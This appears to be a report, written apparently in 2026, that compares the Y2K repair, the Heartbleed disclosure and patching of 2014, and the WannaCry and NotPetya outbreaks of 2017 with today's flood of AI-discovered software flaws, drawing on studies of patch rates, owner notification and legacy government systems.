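If a lack of automation protected the countries that spent little, more computerised countries should have had more failures. Sweden reported 87 glitches and Japan 47, far more than poorer countries did, but both had unusually thorough reporting systems, so the difference may only reflect better reporting. Quiggin calls the automation explanation absurd for a country like Italy. He adds that among countries with many computers, those still relying on old mainframes should have suffered most. A lack of automation probably explains why Bulgaria could spend so little, but it does little to explain Italy's case.

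Some countries received repairs that others had paid for. Multinational companies checked their plants abroad, and a software maker that had corrected a product for American customers could sell the same version elsewhere. If these shared repairs mattered, standard products should mostly have worked, and failures should have clustered in software written for one customer. The cooperation center's list fits that prediction well. Zambia's ministries had trouble with a finance program built in-house. In Venezuela, a temperature monitoring system designed for a single aluminium plant failed, and in Zimbabwe a small government department lost a custom-made system. Ten American states used the same telephone system for unemployment claims, but only Florida and Kentucky had the fault, which was in custom code. The list is only a sample, and it has exceptions, such as an American heart monitor in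 Sri Lanka that failed although its supplier had certified it. Still, Italy's quiet New Year was probably due in part to money spent in other countries.

If late starters also learned from early ones, their repairs should have been quicker and cheaper, and the fall in the price per line of code shows that they were. Quiggin objects that if engineers had to check every device, copying others could not have saved much, and that if copying did work, Australia should have waited too. Both objections have some merit. Checking every device turned out to be unnecessary, but people learned this only because some countries had checked so many. Australia might well have saved money by waiting for American results, but some country had to go first for others to learn from it.

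The last explanation is that people fixed things after the date. This would have produced many short failures and a lot of manual work, and the record contains many examples of both. All 18 instruments that Hong Kong's police used to breath-test drivers failed, and repairs took up to ten days. Rwanda's customs service planned to work by hand until March. A power station in Kazakhstan could not afford to replace its computers, so its staff ran the plant manually, controlling 250 devices at every power unit.

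This evidence favours Quiggin, as does the experience of American companies. Over 70% said in surveys before New Year that they had already had Y2K glitches, and the public had heard about almost none of these. Most of the reports behind Brown and Campbell's account described quick repairs that did not seriously disrupt the business. Schools seem to have managed too, since the Senate committee's long list of glitches includes none at an American school.

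But all the late starters used international banking networks and standard software that others had repaired. Their experience shows how late a country could safely start when others had prepared, but not what would have happened if nobody had.

### How much of the work was necessary?

Some repair was clearly necessary. Without it, many pension, payroll and billing programs would have gone wrong, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center believed that many financial and business systems would have stopped completely. Fixing systems only after they fail also gets harder as failures multiply, because owners compete for the same programmers. A team that can fix one system a day would need a month to fix thirty that failed together. The early failures that companies handled easily came a few at a time, and in January 2000 extra technicians were on standby.

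Defending all of the spending is much harder. Soon after New Year, IDC estimated that the world had overspent by $66–76 billion, including $31–41 billion in the United States, according to Computerworld's *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix?*. Most of the excess went on unnecessary repairs and the rest on contingency plans and extra staff. The estimated excess was between a fifth and a quarter of IDC's worldwide total of $320 billion, so even this critical estimate falls well short of Quiggin's "most". Thomas himself says that some suppliers forced customers into needless upgrades by refusing to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock.

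Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K commission, rejected IDC's estimate because he thought it relied on countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended less on technology. He told Barton, in *Y2K 'hype' cost billions say researchers*, that the complaint was like regretting a fire insurance premium because the house had not burned down. The comparison is fair, but people can pay too much for insurance. The roughly $100 billion that the United States spent would have been worthwhile if it removed a 10% chance of a $1 trillion loss, but each additional billion should be judged by how much of the remaining risk it removes. By late 1999, testers expected only one chip in 100,000 to fail, so more work on chips could achieve very little.

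*A precautionary tale* (Phillimore and Davison, 2002) treats the repair as an example of the precautionary principle, which calls for action against a possible danger before scientists are certain how large it is. Phillimore and Davison were surprised that the companies and governments championing the principle here routinely opposed it on environmental questions such as global warming. Quiggin's account of blame suggests a reason, since a manager could expect to answer personally for a computer failure within months. In his later essay *Y2K*, Quiggin adds that governments did little about the climate despite decades of research, but spent heavily on Y2K with almost no peer-reviewed research into how serious it was or what the alternatives would cost.

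The work also had lasting benefits. Organisations documented old systems for the first time and dropped programs they no longer needed. Emergency managers in all 50 states were on duty at once and in direct contact with the federal emergency agency, which the Senate committee said had never happened before in anticipation of a single hazard. Some writers have credited this preparation with helping the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Quiggin found versions of that claim in a minority of 160 news stories from October 2003. The claim is plausible, because a plan for working without the usual computers is useful whatever has disabled them, but these stories don't measure how much the plans helped. Governments could also have bought emergency planning without paying for the rest of the Year 2000 work.

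The claim that a catastrophe was likely has the weakest support. Thomas concedes that some people had exaggerated the threat, that systems were less dependent on one another than experts had feared, and that supply chains had enough slack to absorb faults. The Senate committee still considered the effort justified, because in 1998 and early 1999 the possible consequences looked too serious to risk doing less. Such a decision can be sound even if the worst outcome was improbable. With no repair at all, the likeliest result was probably months of wrong bills, missed payments and exhausted programmers, along with some dangerous faults in hospitals and factories. Nobody can rule out a general collapse of power and telephones, but the testers found little evidence that one would have happened.

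### How far the comparison holds for AI attackers

In *Y2K 2.0*, Anil Dash (2026) compares the flaws that AI is now finding to Y2K. He argues that organisations everywhere again have to update their systems at once, but this time they don't know which systems are faulty or when the deadline is. He believes that capable experts prevented the worst effects of Y2K, but he isn't sure that they can do it again.

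Security repairs are harder to finish than Y2K repairs because programmers don't know in advance what fault they are looking for. Y2K programmers were looking for dates, so toolmakers could write software to search for them, and a program that had passed its tests was mostly done. Security flaws come in many kinds, and a program that looks clean today may contain one that a better model finds next month. Y2K teams could disband in the spring of 2000, but nobody can say when the search for security flaws will end.

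The biggest difference, though, is that attackers choose their targets. Suppose 50,000 systems remain unrepaired and five of them control something vital. If a fault disables ten at random, the chance that it hits a vital one is about one in a thousand. An attacker who can identify and reach the five will attack those. The low failure rate of embedded chips was reassuring in 1999 because the failures were accidental, but a similar rate would be much less reassuring now.

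For the same reason, Italy's experience is a bad guide. Starting late did little harm in the 1990s because the tools kept improving and the danger did not grow before New Year, whereas attackers look for owners who are late with repairs. Fix on failure may still suit a fault that garbles a small firm's invoices, but not one that lets an intruder copy patient records. Dash expects some attackers to break in and wait quietly, so the owner may see no failure to fix, much as the hospitals that used PathLAN saw none.

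International cooperation may also be harder to repeat. *The Y2K Issue and Implications for Future International Cooperation* (Bosch, 2017) describes Y2K as a technical problem that people readily understood. The cooperation center thought countries worked together because the bug threatened all of them. No government benefited from another country's date fault, but intelligence services use software flaws, so their governments have a reason to keep some flaws secret.

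Other lessons from the Year 2000 repair still apply. Repairs to shared software protected even countries that did little themselves, and security patches work the same way if users install them. Money spent on the maintainers of widely used programs can therefore do more good than the same money divided among the users. Dash says that many of these maintainers are unpaid volunteers who already have to sort through large amounts of poor AI-written code, and that the help pledged so far is small compared with the sums invested in AI companies. Custom systems will need separate attention because they accounted for many of the failures in January 2000.

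Outside pressure also helped get systems repaired. By 1997 most audit firms had warned clients that they could not approve their accounts without proof that critical systems were ready, and Thomas says this set off a rush of repairs. Visa prepared monthly fines for banks whose terminals could not handle cards expiring in 2000. Thomas worries that cybersecurity has no deadline to create the same urgency. Auditors, insurers and large customers could set their own deadlines, but they would have to keep setting new ones.

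Fallback plans are still useful if they don't share the main system's fault. In 1999 the cooperation center warned that a backup controller would not help if its design was similar to the main one's, because both would fail together. An attacker could likewise disable both with one exploit. A vital service therefore needs a backup of a different kind, such as staff who can run it by hand. Dash also suggests asking whether a device needs to be online. Y2K teams rarely had to consider this, because disconnecting a machine didn't protect it from the date change.

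Quiggin wanted governments to evaluate such programmes properly afterwards, and to make it someone's official job to argue against the consensus. Both ideas would suit emergency patching, which leaves the same doubts when little goes wrong, as in the dispute over the repairs of October 2026. Unlike in 2000, researchers can now often test over the internet whether a system still has a flaw, so they can measure how many owners have repaired it and how quickly.

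## Heartbleed, 2014: how fast websites patched

On 7 April 2014 the maintainers of OpenSSL announced a flaw that let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory. OpenSSL is a free library that websites, mail servers and many other programs use to encrypt their connections. Most server owners had no warning, and attackers could use the flaw at once. Within days, researchers were scanning servers to track the patching.

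The flaw was in a minor feature called Heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. Faulty versions of OpenSSL did not check the stated length. If it was longer than the real message, the reply also contained whatever came next in memory, up to about 64 kilobytes at a time. The patch made OpenSSL discard such requests.

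Attackers couldn't choose which part of the memory they received, but they could repeat the request. The replies might contain passwords, private messages or the server's private key, the secret that a website uses to prove its identity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, challenged the public to steal a key this way, and people succeeded, according to lecture notes from NYU. OpenSSL kept no record of Heartbeat messages, so website owners usually couldn't tell whether attackers had stolen anything. The faulty code had been in released versions of OpenSSL since March 2012.

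### Who knew before the public

Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, the fullest study of the repair, give this order of events:

| Date in 2014 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 March | Neel Mehta of Google finds the flaw, and Google patches its own servers |
| 31 March | Cloudflare patches after a private warning |
| 1 April | Google tells the OpenSSL team |
| 2 April | Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, finds the flaw independently |
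| 3 April | Codenomicon tells Finland's national cyber security centre |
| 4 April | Akamai, which also carries traffic for other websites, patches after a private warning |
| 7 April | The Finnish centre tells OpenSSL, which publishes the patch the same day |

OpenSSL had planned to keep the flaw secret until 9 April. Seifried (2014), of the security team at the Linux company Red Hat, wrote the day after the announcement that this was meant to give everyone at least two days to prepare. Early on 7 April, Red Hat emailed other makers of Linux systems, offering details to anyone who asked. According to Perez (2014), of the Debian project, OpenSSL received the Finnish report that afternoon, about two hours before the public advisory. Seifried suspected that OpenSSL published early because, if two groups had found the flaw, criminals probably had too.

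Two groups found Heartbleed within 12 days of each other, after everyone else had apparently missed it for two years. If many people now search the same code with similar AI tools, such coincidences should become more common, and a long embargo will be harder to justify.

Facebook also knew in advance. Amazon Web Services, Yahoo, Twitter, Cisco and the makers of Ubuntu, a widely used Linux system, did not. In the Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure*, the computer scientist Willy Susilo said that Google should have gone to OpenSSL before telling its friends. The security analyst Patrick Gray thought the disclosure had gone about as well as any he had seen, and said that 11 more days made little difference when the bug had already existed for two years. He also warned that groups given advance notice "always leak like sieves".

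Gray is probably right about the 11 days, and by patching early Google protected a very large number of people. The choice of whom to warn is harder to defend. Companies with the right contacts had up to a week's notice, while some makers of operating systems, whose patches other owners were waiting for, had a few hours' notice or none. Durumeric and colleagues think this delayed the repair. As a compromise, Jussi Eronen of the Finnish centre suggested telling vendors that something serious was coming on 7 April without saying what.

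### Popular sites and the rest of the internet

Durumeric and colleagues began scanning 48 hours after the announcement. They sent each server a malformed Heartbeat request that faulty versions answered and patched versions ignored. The reply contained only random filler, so the test read no private memory. They repeatedly scanned the company Alexa's list of the million most popular websites and random 1% samples of public internet addresses.

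Many sites had already patched by then, so the researchers had to estimate how many had been vulnerable at the start. Their upper limit was about 55% of HTTPS sites (those with encrypted connections), because 60% supported Heartbeat and 91% of those ran web server software known to be affected. Their lower limit was about 24%, based on older survey data on two other features that OpenSSL added at the same time as Heartbeat. About 32.6% of sites had at least one of these features, and 72.7% of those ran affected software.

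| | HTTPS sites in the top million | All public HTTPS servers |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable at the start | 24–55% | No estimate |
| After two days | 11.5% | 6.0% |
| After about two months | 3.1% | 1.9% |

On these figures, between half and four-fifths of the affected popular sites were safe within two days, much faster than the months that routine patches take. But progress slowed sharply after two weeks, and between 6% and 13% of the sites vulnerable at the start were still vulnerable in June.

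The largest sites patched fastest. At least 44 of the top 100 had been vulnerable, but only five still were after 22 hours, and none after 48. A separate scan of the top 10,000 at 22 hours found 630 vulnerable sites, or about 15% of those that used HTTPS.

On the wider internet, about 2 million HTTPS servers were vulnerable two days after the announcement, and over half were in ten networks, mostly belonging to hosting companies. Between 22 and 23 April, the vulnerable share of all servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6% because several of these companies patched their machines. One phone call to the right company could therefore have done more than a lot of general publicity. However, some hosts can't patch the machines on their networks. Amazon's networks held almost 9% of the vulnerable servers, but its customers managed them.

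The scans also found 74 kinds of vulnerable devices and software packages, including printers, security cameras, firewalls and equipment for remote access to industrial controllers. Many of the devices probably had no patch available.

### The first attacks came within a day

To learn when attacks began, the researchers searched recorded traffic from two research institutes and from a honeypot, a computer deliberately left vulnerable to attract attackers. The first attempt came 21 and a half hours after the announcement, from a computer at the University of Latvia. They counted 5,948 attempts from 692 sources through the end of April. About two-thirds came from two public services that let people check whether a site was vulnerable, so the total greatly overstates the number of attacks. Outside the honeypot, seven sources succeeded against 12 computers.

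The researchers found no attempts to exploit the flaw before the announcement, in these records or in those of a third research centre. An earlier search of the whole internet was therefore unlikely, at least in the periods the records cover, but someone could still have used the flaw quietly against a few chosen targets. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported signs of a possible attack in November 2013. Bloomberg reported that the US National Security Agency had known of the flaw for at least two years, which the agency denied.

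Even without AI, attackers began exploiting Heartbleed less than a day after it was disclosed in 2014, because the flaw was so simple to use. Nearly all of the largest sites patched in that time, but most other system owners could not have matched their speed.

### A patched server with a stolen key

Patching stopped the leak, but an attacker who had already stolen a site's private key could still use it. A website's certificate is a statement that a certain public key belongs to that site, signed by a certificate authority, a company that browsers trust. Anyone who holds the matching private key can pose as the site. An owner whose key might have been stolen therefore had to create a new one, get a new certificate for it, and ask the authority to revoke the old certificate. Netcraft's *Heartbleed certificate revocation tsunami yet to arrive* explains that without revocation, an attacker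 could keep using the old certificate even after the site had installed a new one.

Few owners did all of this. Durumeric and colleagues followed the popular sites that were still vulnerable after two days. In the month after disclosure, 73% of the vulnerable servers were patched, but only 10.1% of the sites replaced their certificates. Of those that did, 14% kept the same private key, which made the replacement useless. Only 19% of them, or about 2% of all the sites followed, revoked the old certificate.

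These were the owners who patched more slowly, so the figures may be worse than for all affected sites. Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, also included sites that had patched at once. They collected certificates from roughly weekly scans of the internet and used the combination of features each server supported to identify those that had once been vulnerable. In a test on servers already known to have been vulnerable, this method recognised 98%.

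Researchers found 107,712 certificates whose keys attackers could have stolen. Three weeks after the Heartbleed announcement, owners had replaced only 27% of these and revoked less than 13%. After 16 weeks, the figures had risen only to 30% and 14%. Of the replacements that Heartbleed seemed to have prompted, 4.1% reused the old key, a lower rate than among the slow sites. Revocations dropped every weekend, even in April 2014, probably because people had to request and process them by hand.

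Some administrators told the researchers that their servers held nothing sensitive. Others thought they didn't need a new certificate because they had patched quickly, although the flaw had already been exploitable for two years. An earlier case suggests that people were slower to replace certificates when they weren't sure their keys had been stolen. In 2008 a fault in Debian's version of OpenSSL had produced keys that anyone could guess, so every affected key was certainly unsafe. Durumeric and colleagues found that owners patched Heartbleed faster than the Debian fault but replaced their certificates more slowly.

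Revocation was also expensive and unreliable. Some authorities charged for it. When Cloudflare revoked its customers' certificates, one authority's list of revoked certificates grew from 2 kilobytes to 4.7 megabytes, and Cloudflare estimated that distributing the longer list would cost about $400,000 a month. Browsers could also miss a revocation. According to Netcraft's *Certificate revocation*, Google's Chrome by default did not check most certificates with the authority and instead used its own list of the most important revocations. An attacker who controlled the victim's connection could also block an online check. So even if a website's owner did everything correctly, some users' browsers could still accept the stolen certificate until it expired, and Zhang and colleagues found some certificates that would last until 2020.

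### Does it help to tell the owners?

Three weeks after the announcement, Durumeric and colleagues tested whether a direct warning would get the remaining servers patched. They left out embedded devices, which made up 56% of the vulnerable machines they had found, because the owners probably couldn't fix many of them. The other 212,805 servers belonged to networks with 4,648 contact addresses for reporting abuse. The researchers randomly split these contacts into two groups and emailed the first on 28 April and the second on 7 May. The emails listed the vulnerable servers and linked to advice.

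| Contacts that had patched at least one server | Emailed 28 April | Not yet emailed |
|---|---|---|
| After 24 hours | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| After eight days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

After eight days, the warning had raised the share of contacts taking action by about 13 percentage points, a relative increase of 47%. The second group caught up once it was warned too, and both groups levelled off at around 57%. These figures overstate how much of the problem the warning solved, because a contact counted as soon as it had patched a single server.

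All 17 contacts who answered a short survey already knew about Heartbleed and had done some work on it, so lack of awareness was apparently not the main obstacle. They mostly said that they didn't control the servers that were still vulnerable or that their scans had missed them. A list of specific machines is more useful to such people than another general warning.

Heartbleed was unusually famous, so warnings about less famous problems might have less effect. *You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) tested different warnings about three other problems: industrial control systems exposed to the internet, badly configured firewalls, and servers that attackers were using to flood others with traffic. Sending full details directly to the network's contact worked best. After two weeks, contacts who received them were about three times as likely as the control group to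 have fixed an industrial system, and 2.4 times as likely to have fixed a firewall. But even with this method, at most 18% of contacts fixed anything, and many of those fixed only some of their machines. None of the messages helped with the traffic-flooding servers.

Sending the reports through the US government's emergency response team worked no better than sending nothing, and results from national teams abroad varied widely. Messages translated into German or Dutch did worse than English ones, perhaps because recipients thought a translated email from an American university was a scam. Repeating the warning a month later made no difference. None of the five contacts responsible for exposed equipment that used a power-grid protocol had fixed it within ten days. Five is too few to prove much, and these contacts were internet providers, which may have had no authority over their customers'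 equipment.

*Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) describes the results of mass warnings as disappointing and studies a stronger measure, in which the network isolates a vulnerable machine until someone fixes it. Isolation gives owners a good reason to act, but it could do more harm than the flaw if the machine runs a hospital or a waterworks. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) still treats finding reliable contacts for so many owners as an unsolved problem. AI could help search for contacts and write detailed messages, but it can't give an internet provider control over its customers' machines.

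### Counting the servers that remained

The security researcher Robert Graham counted about 600,000 vulnerable servers soon after the announcement and 318,239 a month later. After another month the number had fallen by only 9,000, according to ITPro's *Heartbleed bug still a risk for 300,000 unpatched servers*. Graham concluded that people had stopped even trying to patch. SecurityWeek reported that Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, found 238,000 vulnerable services in November 2015 and 199,594 in January 2017. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *Heartbleed, BlueKeep and other vulnerabilities that didn't disappear* reported that some systems were still exposed years later.

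These numbers are rough. Graham's first count was less than a third of the 2 million that Durumeric and colleagues estimated for about the same time. Scans can miss vulnerable machines because some networks block scanners and firewalls hide machines from outside, although an intruder who gets past a firewall can reach the machines behind it. Graham tested only the usual connection point for secure websites, so he missed mail servers and other services. Because of a bug, the scanner that Durumeric and colleagues used recorded a server as safe if the test timed out, and so missed between 6.5% and 10.5% of vulnerable servers.

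Other errors make the problem look larger. Scans may include honeypots, and the number of websites can be very different from the number of machines. CERT.at (2017), Austria's computer emergency team, found that one server held 809 of the vulnerable Austrian web domains, about half the total, and that these domains were not in use. Another server held 480 and only displayed notices that the domains were for sale. For critical infrastructure, the total matters less than what the machines that are still vulnerable do, which a scan often can't show.

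### Known damage and money for maintainers

The confirmed losses were small for such a widespread flaw. Thieves took 28 bitcoins, then worth about $6,500, from 12 customers of the lending site BTCJam, which repaid them. Within ten days of the announcement, a teenager stole private data from a taxpayer website, according to Tripwire's *Heartbleed still a heartache 1000 days in*. The site belonged to Canada's tax agency, which lost about 900 people's social insurance numbers. Some researchers believe that attackers also used Heartbleed to steal 4.5 million healthcare records, which would be by far the most serious known case. Because attacks left little trace, the true total could be much higher, but nothing suggests a general collapse of online banking or commerce.

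Heartbleed also drew attention to how little money OpenSSL had. Its foundation usually received about $2,000 a year in donations, and only one developer worked on the library full time. Durumeric and colleagues thought a code review would probably have found the flaw. Ben Laurie, a member of the OpenSSL team, said more reviews would need more people, either volunteers or people provided by donors.

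Later in April 2014 the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and about ten other companies each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years to support widely used projects. The initiative soon paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. The sums were modest. Each company's minimum pledge, $300,000 over three years, was less than Cloudflare's estimate of the cost of distributing the longer revocation list for one month. In 2020 the Linux Foundation moved this work into a larger body, the Open Source Security Foundation.

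## WannaCry, 2017: old systems that stay unpatched

WannaCry, which struck on 12 May 2017, did more visible damage than Heartbleed, which let attackers read a server's memory but not control the server. WannaCry was a worm, a program that spreads between computers by itself. It encrypted the files on the Windows machines it reached and demanded a ransom to unlock them. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, although Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier.

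### Why a two-month-old patch wasn't enough

The flaw was in the part of Windows that computers use to share files within an organisation.

| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a patch for the versions of Windows it still supports |
| 17 March | NHS Digital, which runs national computer systems for England's National Health Service (NHS), tells hospitals to install it |
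| 14 April | A group called the Shadow Brokers publishes an exploit widely attributed to the US National Security Agency |
| 28 April | NHS Digital repeats its alert |
| 12 May | The worm starts to spread in the morning, and a researcher stops it in the evening |

Two months is a short time in ordinary patching. At the rate that fitted Cyentia's figures for routine flaws (a half-life of 65 days and a remainder of 23%), 64% of affected machines would still be unpatched after 59 days. The leak in April gave owners a much better reason to hurry, because anyone could now use a working exploit, but they had only four weeks left.

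The National Audit Office, which audits the British government for Parliament, describes what happened in the NHS in its *Investigation* (2017). England had 236 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. The worm locked staff out of computers at 34 of them and at 595 family doctors' practices. Another 46 trusts reported disruption but no infection. Officials identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,000. Five trusts had to send some emergency patients elsewhere, and at least 139 people with possible cancer had an urgent referral cancelled. No organisation reported harm to a patient, but nobody counted the diverted ambulances or the cancelled appointments with family doctors.

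NHS Digital could warn trusts about the flaw but couldn't order them to fix it, and the Department of Health had no formal way to learn whether they had. NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. On 12 May officials finally asked trusts to confirm by midnight that they had installed the patch, a request they could have made in March. By the evening of 14 May, 44% of family doctors' practices had the patch. Some had probably installed it before the attack, but suppliers worked through the weekend to patch others, so at least part of the delay was avoidable.

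A trust's size seems to have affected its risk of infection more than the general quality of its management did. Of the 34 infected trusts, 23 had more staff than the median trust. Some large trusts had inherited many versions of Windows through mergers, and a big network gave the worm more machines to spread to. Inspectors had given their lowest rating for leadership to 12% of the infected trusts and 7% of other NHS organisations, but that is a difference of only one or two trusts, and the inspectors hadn't looked at cybersecurity.

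The NHS was also lucky that the worm contained a kill switch, which stopped it from locking machines if it could contact a certain web address. A researcher activated that address on the evening of the attack. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in two regions, and NHS England thinks this is because the worm reached those regions earlier in the day.

### Was Windows XP to blame?

Most of the machines that WannaCry attacked ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. The security firm Kaspersky put the share at 98.4%, according to Computerworld's *No, Windows XP didn't fuel WannaCry*, and Dark Reading's *WannaCry Hit Windows 7 Machines Most* puts the 64-bit edition alone at 60%. Much of the early news coverage had blamed Windows XP, a 2001 operating system that Microsoft stopped supporting in 2014.

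Kaspersky counted attacks that its software detected and blocked on its customers' computers, not infections. Ars Technica also cites the ratings firm BitSight, which found that 67% of infections were on Windows 7. The two estimates are far apart, but Windows 7 has a clear majority in both.

More than 90% of NHS devices ran Windows 7 and about 5% ran XP, so most infected devices would have run Windows 7 even if the worm had attacked both equally well. Better evidence that Windows 7 was more at risk is Kaspersky's finding that the exploit didn't work reliably on XP. WannaCry was therefore mainly a failure to install a patch that owners already had.

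XP still caused trouble in hospitals. It was built into some MRI scanners, and staff disconnected equipment to protect it from the worm. Before the attack, Microsoft offered an XP patch only to customers who paid for extended support. It released the patch to everyone immediately afterward. Most XP users escaped because the worm worked badly on their machines. A more careful attacker could have adapted the exploit to XP, and AI reduces the effort that takes.

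### NotPetya reached patched machines too

Six weeks later, on 27 June 2017, attackers released NotPetya. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no real way to recover their files. It entered many companies through a tampered update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Once inside, it spread using the same exploit as WannaCry and also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines. With an administrator's password, it could log in to other computers on the network, including patched ones.

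The share of unpatched machines therefore understates the danger inside a network. If a company has 1,000 computers and each independently has a 99% chance of being patched, the probability that all of them are patched is about 1 in 23,000. An attacker who breaks into one neglected machine that holds the right password can take over the others.

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, puts the damage at over $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk, which carries about a fifth of the world's sea freight, stopped for a week. Limiting what each password could open and separating parts of the network would have reduced the damage.

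### How much old technology is still in use?

Figures for spending on old technology often include newer systems too. US federal agencies don't have to report their spending on legacy systems separately, so nobody knows the total. GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) gives a figure of $83 billion for running and maintaining all existing technology, new and old. But *Government tech debt is a national security risk* (2026), an opinion article by Mark Montgomery, says that agencies spend a similar amount, $80 billion a year, on maintaining legacy systems.

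The Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked 24 agencies to name the three systems they most needed to replace, then picked the 11 worst from the 69 answers. These were 23 to 60 years old and cost about $754 million a year to run. Seven had known vulnerabilities that the agencies couldn't remove without modernising the system. Because the agencies and GAO both selected for the worst systems, the list can't show how common such systems are.

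Age alone is also a poor guide to risk. One of the Treasury's tax systems is 51 years old, but its hardware is six months old and its manufacturers still support it. The system that helps run certain federal dams and power plants is 23 years old, as is its hardware, and no manufacturer supports any part of it.

Replacing these systems takes many years. By February 2025, agencies had finished three of the ten modernisations that auditors had identified as most urgent in 2019, and the health department did not expect to finish its own until 2035. Agencies had modernised 28 of the 65 systems on a wider list. Nine of the 11 systems on a newer list had a modernisation plan, but only three of the plans included milestones, a description of the work and a decision about what to do with the old system.

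The British government's *State of digital government review*, published in January 2025, estimated that about 28% of the technology in central government organisations was legacy. This is an average of survey answers that ranged from 10% to 60%, and about 15% of respondents couldn't give an estimate. The answers ranged from 10% to 70% for police forces and from 10% to 50% for NHS trusts. According to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), a minister later told Parliament that the review had found 28% of all "public sector systems" to be legacy, but the figure covered only central government.

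The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) counted at least 228 legacy systems in government departments in March 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Scores of Critical UK Government IT Systems Have Major Security Holes* reports that 28% of those (a separate figure from the earlier 28%) had a red rating, meaning that serious trouble was likely and would be damaging. The count of 228 depends heavily on what departments chose to report. City AM's *Taxpayers on the hook over ‘dangerously outdated’ government IT systems* reports that a single London hospital trust, Guy's and St Thomas', found 371 legacy systems of its own.

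Progress since then is unknown. The responsible department suspended its reporting on legacy systems in 2025 because it burdened other departments, so in April 2026 a minister couldn't tell Parliament how many of these systems they had repaired or retired. In October the government promised an action plan by the end of the year, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026).

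Organisations also disagree about what "legacy" means. The US Defense Department applies the term to systems it plans to retire within three years, which would leave out a 60-year-old system with no retirement date. Theresa Payton, a former White House technology chief, includes anything more than five years old (Matthews, 2026, *US has cyber attack time bomb, says ex-White House chief*). Britain's *Updated Definition of Legacy IT* (2026) covers systems of any age that create an unacceptable burden or risk, for example because their support has ended or too few people know how to maintain them. The British definition is the most useful of the three for security, but figures collected under it won't be comparable with earlier figures.

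Windows 10, a more familiar case, was still on 41.7% of Windows machines when Microsoft ended normal support in October 2025, according to the Statcounter estimate in TechRadar's *Windows 10 end of life has been and gone*. In July 2026 the asset management firm Lansweeper found it on 16.9% of PCs. That figure covers business computers, many of them in health care, drug companies and shops (Windows Latest, 2026), so it doesn't measure the drop since October 2025. *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* (Hale, 2026) reports that the average Windows 10 machine has about three times as many open flaws as one with Windows 11.

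But many Windows 10 computers still receive patches. Microsoft sells extended updates to businesses and has extended the free ones for consumers until 12 October 2027 (James, 2026, *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year*). Owners have to enrol their machines. A computer that isn't enrolled gets none of the monthly fixes (Bissett, 2026, *Microsoft Moved the Windows 10 Deadline in a Footnote*). The share of PCs on Windows 10 is therefore an upper limit on the share that has lost support because Microsoft ended standard support for Windows 10.

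There is much less data on hospital and industrial equipment. The 5% of NHS technology still on XP in 2017 included medical equipment, but the auditors don't give a separate figure for it. WannaCry infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1% of the NHS total, not counting devices that staff disconnected as a precaution. GAO reported in 2024 that 105 of the 138 systems in American air traffic control were unsustainable or potentially unsustainable. That rating reflects missing spare parts and lost expertise as well as security, so the 105 is not a count of systems that attackers could break into.

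### Why old systems are so hard to repair

Remediation starts with finding the affected systems, and even this can fail with old technology. Payton says organisations have customised and extended some systems for decades and may no longer fully understand how the parts interact. A security team may therefore not know which other services would stop if it switched a system off.

Somebody then has to write a patch. If the vendor has closed or dropped the product, the owner could hire a programmer, but only with the source code, which some owners have lost. American agencies were already noting systems with missing source code in their Year 2000 inventories. Even if the code survives, there may be no programmers left who can read it. Eight of the 11 federal systems use outdated programming languages, and agencies sometimes pay extra for the few people who know them. AI tools that help rewrite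 old code may ease this shortage, and British departments have been trying them out.

More products may soon lose support. In POWER magazine, Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, which sells equipment and security services to power companies, predicts "a glut of unsupported software and firmware". He expects that vendors facing large numbers of AI-found flaws will concentrate on current versions and abandon older ones. People running old PHP versions had a similar problem in October 2026.

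A hospital can know about a finished patch and still have a vulnerable scanner while it waits for the manufacturer's approval. NHS trusts generally couldn't update their scanners themselves, and national officials told the National Audit Office that support from the manufacturers was often poor.

In operational technology, the obstacle to patching is often the wait for a planned shutdown. If a plant has one shutdown a year and patches arrive at random times, a patch waits six months on average, even if the vendor and the plant's engineers do everything else the same day. Releasing patches more often doesn't help unless the plant can also stop more often. Some plants have duplicate controllers, so staff can update one while the other runs, but many older plants would need expensive new equipment to do this.

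Replacing an old system removes the whole problem, but replacements have to compete with new projects for money. Half of the respondents to the British survey said that budgets for repairing legacy systems often go to something else. Britain's driver licensing agency, for example, had to move money to meet new policy on electric vehicles. Officials also preferred building new systems to improving old ones, and the environment department ended up with four nearly identical services for trade in agricultural food. Maintaining an old system often costs three to four times as much as a modern alternative, which leaves less money for replacing it.

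Savings alone may not persuade a finance ministry to fund the replacement of old systems. The US government's Technology Modernization Fund had invested about $1.03 billion in 68 projects by June 2025, and 11 of them had together saved $13.5 million, according to GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026). About $1 billion more in savings may come later. But the main benefit of replacing an insecure system is a lower risk of disaster, which agencies can't record as savings.

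### Protection without a patch

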